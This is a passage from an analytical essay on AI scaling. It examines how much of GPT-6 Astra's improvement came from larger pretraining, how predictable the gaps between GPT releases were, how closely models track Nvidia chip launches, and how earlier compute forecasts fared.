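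It is harder to work out how much of Astra's improvement came from its size. OpenAI attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and Astra's system card describes changes at every stage, from the pretraining data to how OpenAI graded answers in reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company can compare Astra with a smaller model that had the same post-training.

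Test settings can also affect scores a lot. Latent Space reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored about 63% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in OpenAI's table, so Astra did much better with either setup, but more than a third of its headline score came from software around the model.

Some results are easier to connect with pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long a task each model could do without writing out any reasoning, based on the time a person would need. Latent Space reports 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Training a model to write longer and better chains of reasoning shouldn't help much on this test. A larger network is one likely explanation for the gain, though a different architecture could have the same effect.

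Astra also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' programming tests while using about a third as many tokens. Ord had found that most of the early gains from reasoning models came from longer answers, but Astra improved with shorter ones. Better pretraining could explain that, but OpenAI could also have used reinforcement learning to reward short answers.

The results on factual knowledge point the other way. Factual knowledge was one of GPT-4.5's clearest improvements over GPT-4o, as expected from a much larger pretraining run. Yet Latent Space reports that Astra's accuracy on Artificial Analysis' test of factual questions was only 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The larger change was that Astra made up answers less often, which OpenAI could have achieved in post-training.

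These results count against the strong claim that larger runs had stopped producing better models. OpenAI's largest run produced its best model, and post-training alone would not easily explain some of the gains. The results don't show that the extra compute was worth its cost, or that it improved the model as much as a similar increase did before GPT-4.

Astra's price somewhat supports the idea that serving costs had held large models back. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4.5's price and slightly less than it first charged for GPT-4. Nvidia advertises a 35-fold lower cost per token for GB200 racks than for its previous systems. That is a marketing figure, but even a much smaller saving would matter. Astra's size is unknown, so part of the lower price may come from a more economical design. Still, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers five months after releasing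 it, whereas it planned to add Astra to ChatGPT Plus subscriptions within days.

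## How well past gaps predict the next one

By March 2023, the gaps between GPT models had been 8, 15 and 34 months, which are very little help in predicting the next one. The timing of Nvidia's chips gives a much narrower prediction, which was right to the month for GPT-4.5 but five to ten months too late for the models of 2026.

### Three gaps as a sample

Suppose the three gaps are random draws from one distribution, and the next gap will be another draw. A log-normal distribution is a reasonable choice because it can't produce a negative gap, and it treats a gap twice as long as usual as no stranger than one half as long. To fit it, take the natural logarithm of each gap:

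- The logarithms of 8, 15 and 34 are 2.08, 2.71 and 3.53.
- Their average is 2.77, which converts back to e^2.77 ≈ 16 months.
- Their standard deviation is 0.726.
- The 80% prediction interval is 2.77 ± 1.89 × 0.726 × √(1 + 1/3) = 2.77 ± 1.58, or about 3 to 78 months.

The factor of 1.89 comes from Student's t-distribution, which widens the interval because three values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 1/3 under the square root allows for error in the average.

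The central guess of 16 months would have put GPT-4's successor in July 2024. But the interval runs from mid-2023 to the second half of 2029, so a lull of almost any length would have been unsurprising. Under this model, there was a 35% chance of waiting at least 23 months, the time until GPT-4.5, and a 28% chance of waiting at least 29 months, the time until GPT-5. Only a gap of more than 15 years would have had less than a 5% chance.

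After a year without a successor, the chance of the gap lasting at least 23 months would have risen to 57%. A year's wait was quite ordinary by the standard of these three gaps, so it gave little reason to think scaling had stalled.

The result also depends on small choices, such as how we date GPT-2. If we use its full release in November 2019, the gaps become 17, 6 and 34 months, and the interval widens to between 2 and 101 months. Adding the 23-month gap to the original three narrows the original interval only to between 6 and 54 months.

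### Why the gaps are not independent

The calculation ignores the order of the gaps, but each was about twice as long as the one before. If we fit a trend to the logarithms of the gaps instead, the predicted next gap is 68 months, which would have put GPT-4's successor in November 2028. The actual gap was far shorter than that and somewhat longer than 16 months. Three gaps are too few to show which method is more reliable.

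The gaps lengthened partly because OpenAI used up the spare capacity that had allowed its early jumps. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 "an unusual overhang" in his essay on the future of AI, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that from GPT-4 onwards, each new model needed an entirely new and much bigger cluster. If he is right, only one of the three gaps resembles the later ones, and nobody can calculate a spread from a single gap.

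The steps also differed greatly in size. Dividing each gap by the number of tenfold increases it contained makes them easier to compare.

| Step | Months | Increase in training compute | Months per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 8 | 23 to 100 times | 4 to 6 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 | 165 times | 7 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 67 times | 19 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 23 | About 10 times | 23 |
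| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 18 | About 3.7 times | 32 |

The sharpest slowdown came before the lull, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At the pace of that step, another tenfold increase would have taken OpenAI 19 months, so GPT-4.5 came only about four months later than that pace implied. The last row is very uncertain, because estimates of the increase range from 1.8 to 7 times. Those estimates imply 21 to 70 months per tenfold increase.

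OpenAI also names its own models, so it can end a gap by giving a model the next whole number. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a member of OpenAI's team who said they "kind of used" the convention of 100 times more compute per whole number, which sounds more like a habit than a rule. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as "GPT-5", the gap between whole-numbered models would have been 23 months instead of 29.

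The length of a gap also depends partly on how well the previous model sold. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. Aschenbrenner describes a cycle in which companies order chips, build a cluster, train a model and sell access to it, then use the revenue to justify a larger order. In his account, GPT-3 was commercially useful only in a few narrow ways, while the revenue that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 would easily have covered the roughly $500 million cost of GPT-4's cluster. Larger budgets can shorten a gap, but the company also has to find more chips and electricity for each larger cluster.

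### The lag from chip to model

Another method uses the chip-to-model lag, which is the time from Nvidia's announcement of a chip to the release of the first leading GPT model that OpenAI trained on it. This lag was steady for the first three pairs of chip and model, at 34 to 36 months.

| Chip and model | Announcement to release (months) | First volume shipments to release (months) | Announcement to end of training (months) |
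|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and GPT-3 | 36 | About 33 | About 35 |
| A100 and GPT-4 | 34 | 34 | 27 |
| H100 and GPT-4.5 | 35 | 28 | About 30 |
| Blackwell and GPT-5.5 | 25 | 15 to 17 | Unknown |
| Blackwell and GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 20 to 22 | About 28 (pretraining only) |

If the lag never changed, the gaps between models would exactly copy the gaps between chips. Any change in the lag adds to the gap or subtracts from it:

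gap between models = gap between chips + change in the lag

Nvidia announced the A100 36 months after the V100, and GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. The H100 followed the A100 by 22 months, and GPT-4.5 followed GPT-4 by 23. On this account, the lull after GPT-4 was shorter than the gap before it because Nvidia had taken less time to announce its next chip.

In March 2023, someone could have forecast the next model's release by adding the average of the first two lags, 35 months, to the date of the H100's announcement. That gives February 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The same method gives February 2027 for a Blackwell model, but GPT-5.5 came ten months before that and Astra five months before. Blackwell followed the H100 by 24 months, while GPT-5.5 and Astra followed GPT-4.5 by only 14 and 18 months.

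If each model gap could equally well have been anything from 12 to 48 months, the probability that the first two would both fall within two months of the corresponding chip gaps is about 1%. That figure overstates the evidence against coincidence, because people noticed the pattern only after seeing the dates, and it failed on the next pair of gaps.

How steady the lag looks also depends on which dates we use. If we count from first shipments, the lag fell from about 33 months to between 20 and 22 for Astra. If we count to the end of training, it varied between 27 and 35 months even among the first three pairs. GPT-4's lag matches the others only because OpenAI held the finished model back for several months. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those months partly to test its systems for serving users before GPT-4 arrived. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 sooner,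 its lag could have been under 30 months, and the three lags would have looked much less alike.

A steady lag wouldn't prove that chips set the schedule. If OpenAI trained a large model every two or three years for other reasons, it would still use the best chips it could get in bulk. Regular chip releases would then produce fairly regular lags, though probably not this regular. GPT-4 started training about two years after the A100 was announced, and training and testing took another ten months. If that was typical, the shortest possible lag was about 34 months, and a model trained just before the next chip came into use would have had a lag of about 58 months. The lags for GPT-3 and GPT-4.5 were both within two months of the minimum, which suggests that OpenAI used each new chip about as soon as it had enough of them.

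#### How firm are the pairs?

Only the first pair is certain, because the GPT-3 paper names the V100. OpenAI didn't disclose the hardware for GPT-4, so the second pair relies on leaks, though they agree with what Microsoft has said about its machines. The pairing of GPT-4.5 with the H100 is inferred from the date and from Epoch AI's estimates of the cluster.

Company statements support the Blackwell pairs. On the day of GPT-5.5's release, Nvidia (2026) posted that OpenAI had "trained and served" the model on GB200 systems, without distinguishing pretraining from post-training. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI used the GB200 cluster only for post-training, GPT-5.5 is a poor match for the earlier pairs, and Astra is a better one. Astra's chip is fairly safe to infer from the Texas site where OpenAI trained it.

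Earlier Blackwell models make the choice harder still. Nvidia says OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on a mixture of GB200s and Hopper chips, the H100's generation, and trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, entirely on GB200s. Those models would give lags of 21 and 23 months. Whether the lag appears steady or sharply shorter therefore depends on whether it is measured to Astra, at 30 months, or to GPT-5.2.

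We face similar choices with the older chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a test of the system it was building for GPT-4, and released it to the public in ChatGPT 30 months after Nvidia announced the A100. If we count every model trained on a new chip, GPT-3.5 should replace GPT-4 in the table.

It is fairest to fix a rule before looking at the dates. One such rule is to count the first model whose pretraining run was larger than any of OpenAI's earlier ones and used mainly the new chip. This excludes GPT-3.5, which was a test run, and probably GPT-5.2. The lags from chip launch to model are then 36, 34, 35 and 30 months if SemiAnalysis is right, and the last is perhaps 25 months if it is wrong. Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, so lags of 25 to 36 months would put the first such model between February 2028 and January 2029. The earlier end seems more likely because the lag from first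 shipments has been shrinking.

### The record across all laboratories

OpenAI's models are a small sample. Other developers faced the same chip supply, so we can include their models by tracking the largest known training run over time, whichever developer ran it.

The earliest relevant record belongs to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that play the board game Go, which DeepMind published in 2017. Epoch AI finds that they were the first two models above 10²³ FLOP. They used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The table starts with AlphaGo Zero and continues with well-known record holders.

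| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Months since previous record | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | More than 10²³ | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 31 | At most 3 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 9 × 10²³ | 17 | 3 times |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 3 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 8 times |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 2.4 times |
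| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 9 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 | 1.1 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 8 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 1.6 times |

The last row is a rough estimate, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 may have been as large as Astra.

The first wait was the longest, and it may have been longer than the table shows. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of compute, and the estimates are uncertain enough that GPT-3 may not have broken the record. In that case the record lasted until some point in 2021, and Megatron-Turing NLG had certainly broken it by October, 48 months after it was set. Scaling continued in those years, with language models growing very quickly from a lower starting point. A record can last a long time because one project went far beyond what anyone else was trying to do.

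The AlphaGo models may not belong in the series. Epoch AI leaves them out of its preferred estimate because DeepMind used most of their compute to simulate games, which produced the training data. Without them, the compute of the ten largest models of the day grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, so a tenfold step takes 19 months. With them, it grew 3.3-fold a year, and a tenfold step takes 23 months, the same time OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that the lull was within the range of normal growth rates.

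Epoch AI also estimated growth for individual companies up to May 2024. The largest models grew about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta. At OpenAI's rate, a tenfold step should have taken about 17 months, or between 12 and 25 months given the estimate's uncertainty of 3- to 10-fold a year. That range is far more useful than the 3 to 78 months from the gaps alone. It is still narrower than a proper prediction interval, because it allows for error in the average growth rate but not for the irregular timing of individual models.

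The size of the largest training run can grow irregularly. If it had grown four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3, it would have reached 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by January 2025. Gemini Ultra still held the record at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the projection was 4 to 11 times higher. A month later, Grok-3 brought the record back within the projected range. Someone checking in January would have found a serious slowdown that was gone by February, although GPT-4.5 had finished training months before either date.

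Since then, the record has again fallen behind the projection, which gives 2 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026. Astra reaches the bottom of that range only if OpenAI trained it with 8-bit numbers for much longer than 90 days. So the evidence of a slowdown is stronger for the 19 months after Grok-3 than for the lull after GPT-4.

### Forecasts made in advance

Patterns are easy to find in dates already known, so forecasts made before the outcome are a better test. However, the forecasts people remember are not a random sample.

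The best-known early forecast was a rumour that GPT-5 would finish training in December 2023. The technology entrepreneur Chen (2023) wrote on Twitter on 27 March, less than two weeks after GPT-4's release, that he had been told this and that OpenAI expected the model to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* then reported that OpenAI was expected to launch GPT-5 later that year, although Chen's date was for the end of training. According to Epoch AI, many people expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

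The rumour was wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 20 months after its training was supposed to have ended. Even if the rumour referred to the model that became GPT-4.5, that model's training probably ended about nine months later than rumoured.

Past gaps would not have exposed the mistake, because the log-normal model gives a 28% chance of a gap of nine months or less. Checking the hardware would have been more likely to expose it. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute was impossible by the end of December, and even one with ten times would have taken seven and a half months on 30,000 H100s, about the largest cluster of 2023. To finish that smaller run in time, OpenAI would have needed all those chips working by the middle of May, about seven months after Nvidia first shipped the H100.

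#### Aschenbrenner's timetable

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner published a timetable in which the largest training clusters grow tenfold every two years. He presented it as a rough calculation.

| Year | Forecast size (H100 equivalents) | Forecast power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | GPT-4's cluster, equal to about 8,000 H100s |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | xAI had 100,000 H100s running by September |
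| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | OpenAI planned a site of this size; Astra used the equivalent of about 250,000 |

The first row describes the past. The second was a fairly easy forecast, because companies were already building such clusters when he wrote. The third is a real test of his forecasting, and he predicted the size of the sites well but the size of the runs less well.

Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at the equivalent of 470,000 H100s in February 2026. If we place Aschenbrenner's figures in the middle of each year, his timetable implies about 680,000 by that date. The timetable has clusters growing tenfold every 24 months, so New Carlisle was only about four months behind. In mid-2025, xAI's 200,000 chips were about five months behind. But by September 2026, OpenAI was still using only a quarter of a cluster of one million H100s for its largest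 run.

His forecast for training compute was better. He expected it to grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year, which is slower than Epoch AI's trend. Counting from GPT-4's release, this implies 9 times GPT-4's compute by February 2025 and 56 times by September 2026. GPT-4.5 used about 10 times GPT-4's compute, and the main estimates for Astra are 37 and 74 times. He also wrote that things had gone quiet after GPT-4 because the next generation of models was "in the oven", at about the time OpenAI was training GPT-4.5.

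#### Power and gigawatt sites

Another online forecast from before GPT-5's release gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of GPUs per training run would slow significantly right after GPT-5. The forecaster assumed that GPT-5 would need 250,000 GPUs and 250 megawatts. GPT-6 would then need 2.5 million GPUs and 2.5 gigawatts. Building that could take four years, which would limit growth to about 1.8-fold a year.

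This forecast is hard to score because GPT-5 was not the giant run that the forecaster expected. The number of chips grew by only about 1.4-fold a year, from about 25,000 for GPT-4 to somewhat over 100,000 for Astra four years later. That is even slower than the reduced rate in the forecast, but the slow growth began before GPT-5, and a shortage of power at a single site doesn't fully explain it. Critics pointed out at the time that Google had already trained Gemini across several data centres. Faster chips made up for much of the slow growth in chip numbers, so training compute grew much more than the number of GPUs.

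A more optimistic forecast from December 2024 came closer. It predicted that companies would build gigawatt training systems in 2025 and that the results would appear in late 2026. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, after training it at a site planned for more than a gigawatt, so the timing was good. But the forecast was for models trained with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 250 times GPT-4's compute, which is three to six times the main estimates for Astra. The forecaster had assumed a training system with 500,000 Blackwell chips, and OpenAI used about a fifth of that.

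The same forecaster expected models of 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to become ubiquitous during 2025. Grok-3 was in that range, and GPT-4.5 probably was too, but OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers within months and made the smaller GPT-5 its main product. You can estimate the largest model a company could train from the number of chips it has, but you can't predict from that number which model it will sell.

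#### Epoch AI's forecasts

In 2024, when no model in its data had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI estimated that leading models would do so in 2024 or 2025 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok-3 passed that level in February 2025, which was within the window but somewhat late. Fourfold growth from Gemini Ultra would have reached it around June 2024.

The second forecast, from September 2025, was that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has said that Astra was its largest run ever, which confirms at least the comparison with GPT-4.5. The forecast was bolder than it looks, because OpenAI had just shown with GPT-5 that it could release a better model without a larger training run.

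Epoch AI's broader forecast was less accurate. It expected that training compute would probably return to its old growth trend of about fivefold a year, though perhaps not for long. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, the compute used in OpenAI's largest training run grew about 3.7-fold in 18 months, or 2.4-fold a year. Even the highest estimate, sevenfold growth over those 18 months, is only 3.7-fold a year.

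The forecasters who looked at hardware mostly got the timing right to within several months. Much of the hardware for 2026 was already visible in 2024 and 2025, because companies order chips and start building sites a year or more before they train on them. The history of GPT releases doesn't provide this advance information. The forecasters' largest errors came from assuming that a company would use a whole site for one training run.
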